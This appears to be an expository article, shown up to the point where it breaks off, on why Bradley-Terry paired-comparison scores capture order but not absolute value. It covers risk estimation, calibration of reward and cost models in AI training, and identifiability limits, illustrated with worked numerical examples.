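# Why Bradley-Terry ranking models capture relative order but not absolute value, and what this means for estimating risk

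## Paired comparisons, scores and measures of risk

The Bradley-Terry model is a statistical method that turns judgements of the form "this one is worse than that one" into a number for each item. Chess federations rate players with a version of it, food technologists compare recipes with it, and AI developers use it to train language models on human preferences. In each case the data are comparisons, which don't show the absolute size of what is being compared. Suppose a panel of engineers takes ten hazards at a chemical plant, two at a time, judges which is likelier to kill someone in the coming year, and gets the order of all ten exactly right. The top hazard might kill someone once a year or once in a million years, with the other nine rarer still, and the ranking would be the same. The panel's judgements are ordinal information, meaning they give only the order of the hazards, so they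 can't settle whether to shut the plant. That decision needs cardinal information, meaning amounts.

### The model

Each item $i$ has a score $r_i$. The chance that $i$ beats $j$ depends on the gap between their scores:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

"Beats" means whatever question the judges answered: tastier, stronger, more dangerous. Two items with equal scores each win half the time. A gap of 1 gives the higher item a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Statisticians call the curve that converts gaps into probabilities the link function, and here it is the logistic curve. An equivalent form replaces each score by its exponential, the strength $s_i = e^{r_i}$:

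$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j}$$

An item of strength 3 therefore beats an item of strength 1 in three comparisons out of four.

Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed results most probable. Suppose A beats B in 3 of 4 comparisons. If A's true chance of winning each comparison is $p$, the probability of that record is proportional to $p^3(1-p)$, which is largest at $p = 3/4$. The odds are then 3 to 1, and the gap between the two scores is the logarithm of the odds, $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. Scores of 1.1 and 0 fit the record, and so do 101.1 and 100, because the data determine only the difference between the scores.

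Suppose B beats a third item, C, in 2 of 3 comparisons, which puts B's score $\ln 2$, or about 0.7, above C's. Score gaps add, so A leads C by $\ln 6$, about 1.8, and the model predicts that A will beat C six times in seven, even though the two have never been compared. In terms of odds, this means the odds of A over C always equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) shows that this rule is enough to derive the model's logistic formula.

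Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, fitted the model to 372 judgements from a taste test of four variations of one product and obtained strengths of 0.11, 0.52, 0.23 and 0.14. The fitted model gives the second variation about 116 wins over the first in 140 comparisons, compared with the 112 that the tasters recorded. Nobody had compared the third variation with the fourth, but the strengths imply that the third would win about 62% of the time. Bradley's test of fit gave no reason to doubt the model for these data.

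Ten items form 45 pairs, and each pair could have its own win probability. The Bradley-Terry model describes all 45 probabilities with nine free parameters, which works only if the items lie along a single line from worst to best. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives rock-paper-scissors as the standard counterexample. Each move beats one rival and loses to the other, so no set of scores can reproduce the pattern.

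### From handwriting and chess to reward models

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, proposed a way to measure qualities that have no physical measure, such as the excellence of a piece of handwriting. He supposed that an observer's impression of a specimen varies between occasions. Observers will then disagree often about two specimens of similar quality and seldom about two of very different quality, so the rate of disagreement can be used to calculate the distance between them. Thurstone used the normal curve where the Bradley-Terry model uses the logistic. He chose one specimen as an arbitrary origin and took the spread of the impressions as his unit of measurement, which he later called "frankly subjective" in *The Measurement of Value*.

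Ernst Zermelo arrived at the logistic version at almost the same time, in a paper on chess tournaments that some authors date to 1928 and others to 1929. He wanted to rate players who had not all met each other equally often, and he tried the method on the New York tournament of 1924. Glickman writes in *Introductory note to 1928* that the subject then received little attention for about 25 years. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered the model in 1952, apparently without knowing of Zermelo's paper. In one of their examples, two judges tasted roast pork from hogs on different diets. Elo chess ratings use the same formula. Hamilton and colleagues report that models fitted with the normal and the logistic link are usually very similar, so the choice between them rarely matters much in practice.

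Bradley recommended paired comparisons for cases where "no natural measuring scale" exists. He thought tasting was easier when judges had few samples to consider at once and less chance of sensory fatigue. Paired comparisons are attractive for risk assessment because an engineer who has no idea whether a valve fails once in ten thousand years or once in a hundred thousand may still have a firm view about which of two valves is more worrying. But Bradley was writing about taste and smell, and the ease of comparing two samples of pork does not guarantee that people compare rare disasters well.

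AI developers adopted the model for a similar reason. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, so developers have a language model write two responses to the same prompt and ask a person which is better. They then use many such choices to train a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, describes the Bradley-Terry version as the canonical one. The training penalty for each pair is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the person's choice. The penalty is 0.69 if the two responses score equally, 0.13 if the preferred response scores 2 higher, and 2.13 if it scores 2 lower. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average penalty. The language model is then trained to write responses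 that earn high scores, with the reward model standing in for the human judge.

A chess federation estimates each player's rating from that player's games, whereas a reward model computes a score from the text of a response, so it can score responses that no person has ever compared. Developers can also train a reward model on harm by asking which response is more harmful. This is usually called a cost model, and a higher score means a worse response. No one supplies a correct absolute score in either case. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point about the training objective, and also warns that people's judgments are fallible because they make them under time pressure and may reward a confident answer that is wrong.

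### Scales of measurement

The conclusions we can draw from a number depend on how it was produced. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) classified scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing information.

On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers has meaning. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals, where any relabelling that keeps the order is as good as the original. The numbers are enough to tell which of two minerals is harder and to find the median specimen, which stays the same under any such relabelling. An average is unreliable because relabelling can change which specimens fall above or below it.

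Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit is an interval scale. The zero is a convention, but equal differences on one scale are equal on the other. The steps from 10 to 20 and from 20 to 30 degrees Celsius are both 18 degrees in Fahrenheit. Ratios, however, depend on the choice of scale. Twenty is twice ten, but the same two temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50, so 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10.

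Length is measured on a ratio scale, which has a true zero and allows only changes of unit, such as from metres to inches. A board twice as long as another in metres is also twice as long in inches. Money lost, deaths and accidents per year are ratio quantities too. Bradley-Terry scores have no true zero, because adding 100 to every score leaves the model's predictions unchanged. A score of 4 therefore does not mean that a hazard is twice as dangerous as one with a score of 2.

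Statisticians have argued ever since about whether this classification should restrict which calculations an analyst may perform. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to its use in the design of statistical software, and Stevens himself admitted that "illegal" averages of ordinal data often lead to fruitful results. Estimating risk requires only a more modest use of the scheme, which *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) traces to Stevens's own principle that a conclusion should not change when one legitimate set of numbers replaces another. If adding 100 to every score would reverse a claim about danger, the claim depends on an arbitrary choice of zero.

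### Measures of risk

Risk assessors summarise uncertain losses in several ways. For example, a plant might face ten equally likely losses next year, in thousands of dollars: 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 30 and 140.

| Measure | Definition | Value for the ten losses |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | The sum of each loss times its probability | 20 |
| Probability of exceeding a threshold | The chance of a loss above a chosen amount, here 10 | 20% |
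| Quantile, or value at risk | The loss that outcomes exceed with a stated small probability, here 10% | 30 |
| Conditional value at risk (CVaR) | The average loss over the worst stated fraction of cases, here the worst 20% | 85 |

An insurer setting a premium for many such plants would start from the expected loss. But it doesn't show that the single worst outcome contributes 14 of the 20 and the other nine together contribute 6. CVaR, a common measure of tail risk (the risk from rare and very bad outcomes), focuses on the worst end of the list. The quantile marks where the worst tenth begins but doesn't measure how bad losses become beyond that point. It would still be 30 if the loss of 140 were 31 or 31,000 instead.

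All four measures are calculated from dollar amounts. Someone who knew only the order of the ten outcomes could identify the worst one but could not fill in the right-hand column. If the largest loss were ten times as large, the order would stay the same, but the expected loss would rise from 20 to 146. The measures differ in how much information they require beyond the order.

### Two senses of calibration

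A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as the forecasts imply. For a Bradley-Terry model, the natural events to use are wins. The model has preference calibration if, among all the pairs in which it gives the first item a 75% chance of winning, the first item wins about 75% of the time, and the same holds at other percentages.

The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error, which *RewardUQ* (2026) applies to reward models. The analyst sorts predictions into bins, finds the difference between the average prediction and the observed win rate in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. Suppose a reward model predicts 60% for a hundred pairs and 90% for another hundred, and the actual win rates are 55% and 80%. The differences are 5 and 10 points, so the error is 7.5 points. The model might still have picked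 the likelier winner in every pair, so its accuracy doesn't determine its calibration. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) found that the two correlate strongly but not perfectly among reward models.

A forecast can be well calibrated overall only because its errors cancel out. Thies and colleagues give the example of a weather forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain under two different seasonal patterns. If it rains on 20% of such days under one pattern and 40% under the other, and the two are equally common, the forecast is perfectly calibrated overall but too high under the first pattern and too low under the second.

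Value calibration is agreement between a score and some quantity outside the comparisons, such as money lost, injuries or the probability of an accident. The word "calibration" alone can refer to either this or preference calibration. *CHARM* (2025), for example, presents a method for calibrating reward models with scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two AI systems. Its check compares win rates computed from a reward model's scores with those predicted from the systems' Elo ratings. Both quantities are win rates, so the check tests preference calibration and does not show how much better or more harmful any answer is.

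A Bradley-Terry model can predict preferences accurately without measuring how much worse one event is than another. Suppose judges call chemical spill A worse than spill B in 75% of comparisons, and the model assigns a score gap of 1.1, which correctly predicts that rate. The clean-up of A may have cost 10% more than that of B, if the judges had good information and could detect a small difference, or fifty times more, if they had only a confusing file to go on. The win rate is 75% in both cases, so a million more comparisons under the same conditions would give a more precise estimate of it but would not show which case is true.

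*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls a reward model "not an absolute measurement device" and recommends judging it by its accuracy on fresh pairs, its calibration and its effects in use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) considers a developer who wants to block responses that are too likely to be unsafe. A single reward score cannot be read as a probability, so the developer needs an additional step that converts scores into probabilities. Fitting that step requires responses that someone has separately labeled as safe or unsafe, because the comparisons used to train the reward model do not contain that information.

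## What Bradley-Terry scores determine and what they leave open

Suppose the engineers at the chemical plant compare three hazards many times and the fitted scores are 2, 1 and 0. The model then gives a 73.1% chance that a judge will call the first hazard worse than the second, the same chance for the second over the third, and 88.1% for the first over the third. Scores of 102, 101 and 100 give the same three percentages, because a constant $c$ added to both scores drops out of the gap:

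$$(r_i + c) - (r_j + c) = r_i - r_j$$

The probability of a whole record of comparisons is a product of win probabilities, so the two sets of scores give any record the same probability, however many comparisons it contains. Statisticians would therefore say that the level of Bradley-Terry scores is not identified, meaning that even unlimited comparisons would not determine it.

Analysts resolve this by choosing a level themselves. They may set one item's score to zero, make the scores average zero, or scale the strengths to add up to 1, as in Bradley's taste test of four recipes. Adding a fifth recipe would have shrunk all four strengths without changing how the food tasted. Similarly, a score of zero does not mean that a hazard is harmless. To give zero a meaning, the judges would need something else to compare the hazards with, such as an outside option of calling them all acceptable.

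### Gaps in units of disagreement

A Bradley-Terry model learns more than an order. Scores of 4, 2 and 0 rank the three hazards the same way as scores of 2, 1 and 0, but the first set predicts win rates of 88%, 88% and 98%, while the second predicts 73%, 73% and 88%. A few hundred comparisons would be enough to distinguish the two sets. Under the logistic assumption, the gap between two items' scores is the logarithm of the odds that one beats the other, so enough comparisons between them determine the gap. The scores therefore carry some cardinal information.

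The unit of that information is the noise in the judgements. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, spell out assumptions that lead to the model. Each response has a fixed true utility, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the annotator picks the response with the higher total. If the difference between two biases follows a logistic distribution with spread $b$, then

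$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mu_A - \mu_B)/b}}$$

where $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the true utilities. A utility difference of 2 with a spread of 1 gives a win rate of 88.1%, and so does a difference of 20 with a spread of 10. The comparisons reveal only the quotient. Two panels that hold the same views about the same hazards on average will produce different gaps if one panel is more erratic, and whether a gap in these units measures importance is a separate question.

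Because noise in judgments provides information, perfectly consistent judges reveal less than inconsistent ones. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proved this for agents that act over many steps. A reward function assigns a number to each step, and the return of a trajectory (a sequence of steps) is the discounted sum of those numbers. A person compares trajectories, and an algorithm tries to recover the reward function from the comparisons. The paper examines what would remain unknown after infinitely many comparisons.

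| Data | What remains open |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | A constant added to every return |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | Nothing about steps that can occur |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | At least the unit; at most any rescaling that keeps the order and the zero |
| Noiseless choices between lotteries over whole trajectories | The constant and the unit |

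The noise here follows the Bradley-Terry model, and the theorems assume its level is known. With whole trajectories, an algorithm also can't tell how a return divides among the steps, because moving reward from one step to another doesn't change any comparison. Fragments remove the free constant because they include the empty fragment, whose return is exactly zero. Comparing a single step with the empty fragment shows whether the step is good or bad in itself. The empty fragment is an anchor, an item whose absolute value is known independently of the comparisons, and the ten hazards at the chemical plant include no such item.

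Skalse and colleagues also give a test for whether missing information matters: it doesn't if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same answer. Picking the worst hazard passes this test, since adding 100 to each score leaves the same hazard on top, but deciding whether that hazard is acceptable does not. Noiseless comparisons are not enough even to choose the best action when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose one repair is certain to lead to a minor leak, and another has equal chances of leading to no leak or an explosion. If the values of no leak, a minor leak and an explosion are 0, −1 and −100, the certain leak is the better choice. If they are 0, −60 and −100, the gamble is better, even though the order of the outcomes is the same.

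### When the gaps are not identified either

The recovery of gaps from noise requires judges who sometimes disagree. Suppose A beats B in all ten of their comparisons. A gap of 5 gives that record a probability of 94%, and a gap of 10 raises it to 99.95%. Every increase in the gap improves the fit, so no finite gap is best. If the judges are truly unanimous, collecting more comparisons doesn't help. The number that the software prints then depends on a cap on the scores, on a penalty for large ones or on when the analyst stopped the program. (A small sample can produce the same trouble when the true win rate is merely close to 100%.)

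*ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on training reward models, notes that the best-fitting scores for a fixed set of items are identified up to a constant when the graph of comparisons is strongly connected. In such a graph, a chain of wins leads from any item to any other, as when A has beaten B, B has beaten C, and C has beaten A. A panel that agrees unanimously on the order of ten hazards produces no chain from the bottom of the list to the top, so its comparisons establish only the order.

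A second requirement is the right link function. In *Model inference for ranking from pairwise comparisons*, Sánchez Catalina and Cantwell (2025) try to infer the link and the scores together from the same results. They show that the link is not identified without further assumptions, because an analyst can relabel the scores and adjust the link to compensate without changing any win probability. They also warn that a wrong link can greatly distort the inferred scores.

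One possible link function assumes that a fixed share of judgements are coin tosses and the rest follow the logistic curve. Suppose one pair of hazards has a win rate of 73.1% and an unrelated pair has 88.1%. Under the plain logistic link, the score gaps are 1 and 2. If a fifth of all judgements are coin tosses, the gaps become 1.3 and 3.7, so the second is almost three times the first instead of twice. The order within each pair stays the same, but how much wider the second gap is depends on the assumed share of coin tosses.

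Hamilton and colleagues found that the normal and logistic links usually give similar results, but the real link may resemble neither. Sánchez Catalina and Cantwell estimated it for 11 real datasets with both smooth polynomials and a neural network, and the two methods largely agreed. The four datasets on animal dominance had similar curves. The five on human games formed another cluster, and the curves for the two on academic hiring were closer to those for animals than to those for games. Sánchez Catalina and Cantwell do not treat these curves as the truth, since the model behind them is probably a simplification too. Their results still give reason to doubt that one curve suits every kind of comparison, and none of the datasets concerns judgements of danger.

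The gap between two items' scores is also undetermined when the judges never compare the items, even indirectly. Suppose one team compares three valves and another compares two pumps. The valves might score 2, 1 and 0, and the pumps 1 and 0. Adding 100 to both pumps' scores changes no prediction that either team could check, so the data do not show whether the worst valve is more dangerous than the worst pump. *ResponseRank* makes this point about reward models whose training comparisons never cross from one domain to another. Its method also trains on the strength of each preference, but the problem remains because even a strong preference between two valves does not compare either one with a pump.

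A single valve-pump comparison repeated many times would connect the two groups, but every estimated gap between them would then depend on that one comparison. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) measures how well a set of comparisons connects its items. For an ordinary list of items, this measure is equivalent to a standard quantity from graph theory that falls to zero when the graph of comparisons splits into pieces. The paper's bound on the error in the gaps is inversely proportional to the measure.

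They applied a version of this measure to four public preference datasets. They trained a simple reward model on 10,000 pairs from each dataset and tested all four models on the same general-purpose instructions from UltraFeedback.

| Training data | Connectivity to the test responses (× 10⁻⁴) | Average gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.3 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.9 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
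| SHP | 15.1 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 9.0 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasise safety comparisons, which reveal little about how ordinary answers differ, and the models trained on them did worst. The pattern is loose, since PKU-SafeRLHF has the lowest connectivity but not the lowest accuracy, and UltraFeedback had the advantage of matching the test. Still, it suggests that scores learned from harm comparisons are unreliable for quite different kinds of responses.

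### One free constant for every prompt

Reward models have the valve-and-pump problem on a very large scale. Annotators normally compare two answers to the same prompt, which makes every prompt a separate group. *From Approximation to Emergence* states the consequence as a theorem. Take any function $c(x)$ of the prompt $x$ and add it to the score of every answer $y$ to that prompt:

$$r'(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)$$

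The new scores predict the same preferences as the old ones because both answers in a comparison share a prompt, so $c(x)$ cancels. A reward model therefore has one free constant for each prompt, whereas the hazards at the plant had only one in total.

A cost model might give two answers about removing a stain harm scores of 3 and 2, and two answers about storing pesticide scores of 1 and 0. The comparisons support the claim that the first stain answer is probably more harmful than the second, but not that it is more harmful than either pesticide answer. Subtracting 5 from both stain scores gives −2 and −3, which fit the comparisons equally well and put the stain answers below the pesticide answers. A filter that blocks every answer scoring above 2 would block one stain answer before the change and none of the answers after it.

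Many uses of a reward model avoid this difficulty. A developer choosing the best of several answers to one prompt needs only their order. Sun and colleagues argue that this choice doesn't require the Bradley-Terry model, because any increasing transformation of the true reward would pick the same answer. But other uses compare scores from different prompts with a common standard. Besides safety filters, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* mentions routing, where a system uses a confidence estimate to decide where to send a request. A fixed threshold works for that decision only if a given score means the same thing on every prompt.

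A developer might reply that a reward model has no separate constant for each prompt. It is one network with one set of parameters, and whatever it learns about dangerous instructions on one prompt carries over to the next. This is true, and it explains why a trained network gives definite scores that may look sensible across prompts. A simplified cost model shows where they come from:

$$r = w \times (\text{dangerous steps in the answer}) + v \times (1 \text{ if the prompt mentions chemicals, otherwise } 0)$$

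Comparisons within a prompt can determine $w$, because one answer may contain more dangerous steps than the other. They can't determine $v$, because its term is the same for both answers and cancels. Training leaves $v$ at its starting value unless some other part of the procedure moves it. Even $w$ can be used to compare answers across prompts only if we assume that a dangerous step counts equally in every prompt. That assumption may be reasonable, but it can't be checked with the usual test data, which are fresh pairs of answers to the same prompt. The models with $v = 0$ and $v = 50$ make identical predictions on those pairs.

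Training can also set the offset deliberately. *RewardUQ* includes a loss with a penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair. Scores of 3 and 1 incur a penalty proportional to 16, while scores of 1 and −1, which have the same gap, incur none. The penalty keeps scores from drifting by pulling the midpoint of every pair towards zero. In a cost model, it would pull two recipes for poison towards the same average as two tips about houseplants. The resulting offset is definite, but it is a poor guide to which prompt produced the more harmful answers.

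Reward models depend even more on shared parameters because their data are sparse. Sun and colleagues contrast these data with Chatbot Arena, where 130 AI systems had taken part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 each on average. In reward-model data, each response typically appears in only one comparison, so $N$ responses give $N/2$ comparisons. Without shared parameters to relate the responses, almost every pair would be its own isolated group.

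As a remedy, Sun and colleagues propose comparing answers to different prompts, and they see no inherent advantage in keeping to a single prompt. Enough of these comparisons would leave only one free constant for the whole model. However, the judges would need a question that makes sense across prompts. They could be asked which answer is more harmful, but it would be hard to say whether a poem is better than a tax calculation.

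### What training recovers from imperfect data

So far the discussion has assumed that people's preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) explains that scores can reproduce a set of win rates exactly only if the log-odds around every cycle of items add up to zero. For example, if three items have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the log-odds of the first over the second, the second over the third and the third over the first are 1, 1 and −2. The paper shows that the log-odds generally stop adding up to zero when annotators pay more attention to some comparisons than to others. Even when they do add up to zero, the scores may not measure what the developer wanted. If annotators consistently prefer short answers or familiar formats, the log-odds can still add up to zero, and the fitted scores will include that preference.

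Developers fit the model whether or not the condition holds. Pukdee and colleagues prove that minimising the usual training penalty is equivalent to minimising the average mismatch between each pair's true win rate and the model's prediction. They measure the mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and weight each pair by how often it occurs in the data. Training therefore finds the closest match to the observed preferences, by this measure, that a Bradley-Terry model can express.

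Bradley-Terry scores depend on how often each pair is compared. In rock-paper-scissors, equal numbers of each contest give three equal scores. If the data include paper against rock twice as often as each of the other two contests, the best fit puts paper at 0.42, scissors at 0 and rock at −0.42. Paper ranks first because of the mix of contests, although the rules favour no move.

Pukdee and colleagues checked the theorem on artificial data with 16 items. They took preferences that fit the model and altered them so that no scores could reproduce them, but the best-fitting scores stayed the same. Adding comparisons brought the estimated scores close to the best-fitting ones in both versions, but did not remove the mismatch between the altered data and the model. After 131,072 comparisons, the average error in the predicted win rates was 2.8 percentage points for the data that fit the model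 and 6.6 points for the altered data.

The same paper gives a formula for the score when a developer samples winners and losers independently, for instance by having one system write good answers and another write bad ones. Let $p_+(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a winning answer to prompt $x$ is $y$, and $p_-(y \mid x)$ the same for a losing answer. The chance of drawing $y$ as the winner and $y'$ as the loser is $p_+(y \mid x)\,p_-(y' \mid x)$, and the chance of the reverse is $p_+(y' \mid x)\,p_-(y \mid x)$. Dividing one by the other gives the odds that $y$ beats $y'$, and these odds have the Bradley-Terry form with

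$$r(x, y) = \ln \frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)}$$

An answer that makes up 6% of winners and 2% of losers scores $\ln 3$, or 1.1. One that makes up 1% of winners and 2% of losers scores −0.7. The formula gives a score of zero to answers equally common among winners and losers, but that zero depends on how the answers were sampled, and the comparisons still don't determine the constant for each prompt. If the developer replaces the system that writes the losing answers with one that produces the first answer 6% of the time, the same text's score falls from 1.1 to 0.

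Common ways of building preference data affect the scores just as directly. In best-of-$N$ sampling, a language model writes $N$ answers to a prompt and a judge picks the best as the winner. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, first analyse a version in which the loser is a separate random answer from the same language model. They assume that a true reward exists and that the judge always identifies the highest one. The learned score is then

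$$r(x, y) = \ln \frac{P_{\text{best of } N}(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

where $P_{\text{base}}$ is the language model's own distribution of answers. If each individual answer is rare, the fraction is close to $N F^{N-1}$, with $F$ the proportion of the language model's answers that are no better than $y$. The gap between two answers is therefore about $(N-1)$ times the logarithm of the ratio of their values of $F$.

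With $N = 2$, the gap between an answer at the 90th percentile and one at the 45th is 0.7, which implies a win rate of 67%. The gap grows to 2.8 (94%) with $N = 5$ and 6.2 (99.8%) with $N = 10$, although the answers and their true rewards stay the same. Changing the language model can also change the gap. If more of the model's answers fall between these two, so that the weaker one drops to the 30th percentile, the gap at $N = 5$ grows from 2.8 to 4.4.

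The true reward affects this formula only through $F$, which depends on the order of the answers and on how often the language model produces them. If the worst answer became a thousand times worse, its score would not change. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the scores preserve the ranking, but the size of each gap between scores comes from the sampling procedure.

In practice, developers usually take the loser from the same $N$ answers, at random or by picking the worst. The winner is then always truly better than the loser, so the labels never contradict each other and the ideal score gaps are infinite, as with unanimous judges. Pukdee and colleagues show that, for networks with capped scores, the learned gaps approach those learned from independently drawn losers as $N$ grows.

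### Calibration measurements on reward models

Thies and colleagues measured how well the score gaps of current reward models predict preferences, using RewardBench 2, a benchmark that presents each prompt with four answers, one of them correct. They tested the Bradley-Terry reward models listed on its public leaderboard and left out a category of prompts that allows several correct answers. Under the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula to more than two items, an answer's probability of being the best is its strength divided by the sum of the four strengths. The researchers calculated the expected calibration error of these probabilities against the benchmark's correct answers.

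Calibration and accuracy correlated most strongly on prompts about safety and prompts that test whether an answer stays on topic, and least strongly on mathematics and instructions with precise constraints. Thies and colleagues suggest that correctness is more a matter of degree in the first group, whereas in mathematics a small error can make an answer wrong, so confidence is a poorer guide to correctness.

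The study's appendix gives the probability as an answer's reward divided by the sum of the four rewards, which is correct if "reward" means strength. Reward models output scores, which an analyst has to exponentiate to get strengths. Scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0 then give the top answer a 53% chance, and adding 100 to each score doesn't change that. Dividing the raw scores instead would give 50% before the addition and 25% after it.

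Unlike accuracy, this kind of calibration test checks the size of the gaps between scores. Doubling the four scores keeps their order but raises the top answer's probability from 53% to 78%, and at most one of those figures can match the observed frequency. The test cannot check the overall level of the scores, because each probability compares answers to a single prompt. Adding 50 to every score on medical prompts would not change the calibration error. A good result also doesn't establish value calibration. The benchmark records which answer is correct but not how much harm a mistake would do, so a wrong answer that wastes an afternoon counts the same as a wrong dose that kills a patient.

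## Why a gap in scores need not be a gap in value

Suppose judges compare two answers about baking that are identical except that one corrects a typo. They also compare two answers about a heart drug that are identical except that one corrects a dose that would kill the patient. In both cases they prefer the corrected answer 95% of the time. The odds are 19 to 1, so the Bradley-Terry model puts a gap of $\ln 19$, or about 2.9, between the scores in each pair. A developer who added up these gaps to choose between fixing two typos and fixing one fatal dose would get 5.9 for the typos and 2.9 for the dose.

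The model predicts both win rates correctly. The trouble comes from reading the gap as an amount of value, which makes sense only if three premises hold:

1. Judges choose by value plus noise, as Sun and colleagues assume.
2. The noise has the same size for every pair.
3. That size is constant in units of value, so a unit of noise stands for the same number of dollars or injuries among small harms as among large ones.

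If all three held, saving the patient would be worth exactly as much as correcting the typo. At least one must be false here, and there are reasons to doubt each.

### Judges who overlook the difference

The judges behind the 5% of judgements that favoured the fatal dose probably missed a changed digit, rather than weighing the two answers and finding the lethal one better, as the first premise implies. In that case, the win rate measures how easy the error is to spot. If a tenth of the judges overlook the difference and pick at random, while the rest always choose correctly, the corrected version wins 95% of the time whatever the correction is worth.

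*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) similarly argues that an obvious spelling error and dangerously wrong medical advice would both produce choice frequencies near 100%. It adds that developers typically have only one comparison per pair, so they don't observe these frequencies anyway.

Even when judges choose by value plus noise, their choices can mislead an analyst if the noise is lopsided. Suppose a judge perceives one answer as better than its rival by 1 unit on 60% of occasions and as worse by 4 units on the other 40%. The judge picks it 60% of the time, although on average it is worse by 1 unit. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, use noise of this kind to show that an analyst can't infer anything about preferences from choices alone, not even their order, without assuming something about the distribution of the noise. Nobody can check that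 assumption directly, because nobody observes utility. They cite a dataset on risky choices that counted against standard expected utility theory when analysts assumed equal noise in every choice, but not when they let the noise vary.

### Pairs that are harder to compare

Thurstone's law of comparative judgment, in its general form, does not assume equal noise. Each item has its own spread, $\sigma$, and the errors on two items can be correlated:

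$$\mu_1 - \mu_2 = x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the true values, $r$ is the correlation between the errors, and $x_{12}$ is the point on the normal curve that matches the win rate, which is 1.64 for 95%. Suppose both spreads are 1. If the errors are independent, a 95% win rate implies a difference in value of 2.3. But if the two items are nearly identical texts, a judge who misjudges one will probably misjudge the other in the same way. With a correlation of 0.99, the same win rate implies a difference of only 0.23.

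*Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) gives the example of health insurance plans that differ in monthly cost, provider network and covered services. People may choose inconsistently between two plans because they are hard to compare, even though one is much better. The loss from a mistaken choice can then be far larger than the choice frequency suggests. Economists call the assumption that rules this out Simple Scalability. It holds that the chance of choosing one option over another depends only on their positions on a single scale of utility.

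Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, measure how easy two options are to compare by dividing the difference in their total value by the sum of their absolute differences on each feature. Suppose one answer beats another by 3 points on accuracy and ties on clarity. The ratio is 3/3, or 1, the easiest possible comparison. A third answer beats a fourth by 13 points on accuracy but loses by 10 on clarity. The difference in total value is again 3, but the ratio is 3/23, or 0.13. If judges err on 5% of the easiest comparisons and the better answer's win rate rises linearly with the ratio, starting from 50% at a ratio of 0, the win rates are 95% and 56%. The Bradley-Terry gaps are then 2.9 and 0.24 for the same difference in value.

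The formula also gives the two corrections the same win rate. Each corrected answer is at least as good as the original in every respect, so its ratio is 1 whether the correction saves the reader a second or saves the patient's life. Both win rates are therefore at the maximum, which depends only on the rate of slips.

Shubatt and Yang tested the idea on choices between products with several features, between lotteries, and between payments at different dates. When people faced the same problem again, they were 15 percentage points more likely to change their choice on the hardest comparisons than on the easiest. Options of nearly equal value also lower the ratio and could explain some of this, but Shubatt and Yang report that neither closeness in value nor differences between people can fully explain the pattern.

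Data pooled from many people are harder to interpret. In a snack experiment that Si reanalyses, people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time and M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time. Adding the two Bradley-Terry gaps predicts that people will choose KitKat over fruit snacks 88% of the time, but they did so only 61% of the time. This may be because chocolate and fruit are hard to compare. Si shows that a mixture of people with different but consistent tastes could also produce these figures, and that such mixtures explain the violations well both in this dataset and in one on image similarity. (No such mixture could produce win rates of 90%, 90% and 60% for the same three comparisons.) Under either explanation, the 61% doesn't measure how much anyone prefers KitKat to fruit snacks.

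### Noise that grows with the amounts

The third premise can fail even when every pair is equally easy to compare. People often perceive magnitudes by ratio, so a judge who can barely tell a $10 loss from a $12 loss can barely tell $1,000 from $1,200. If the judge picks out the larger loss 75% of the time in both cases, the score gap is about 1.1 in both, although the differences are $2 and $200. Experiments on social judgements in the early 1960s similarly found that scales built from paired comparisons were approximately the logarithm of scales built by asking people directly for ratios.

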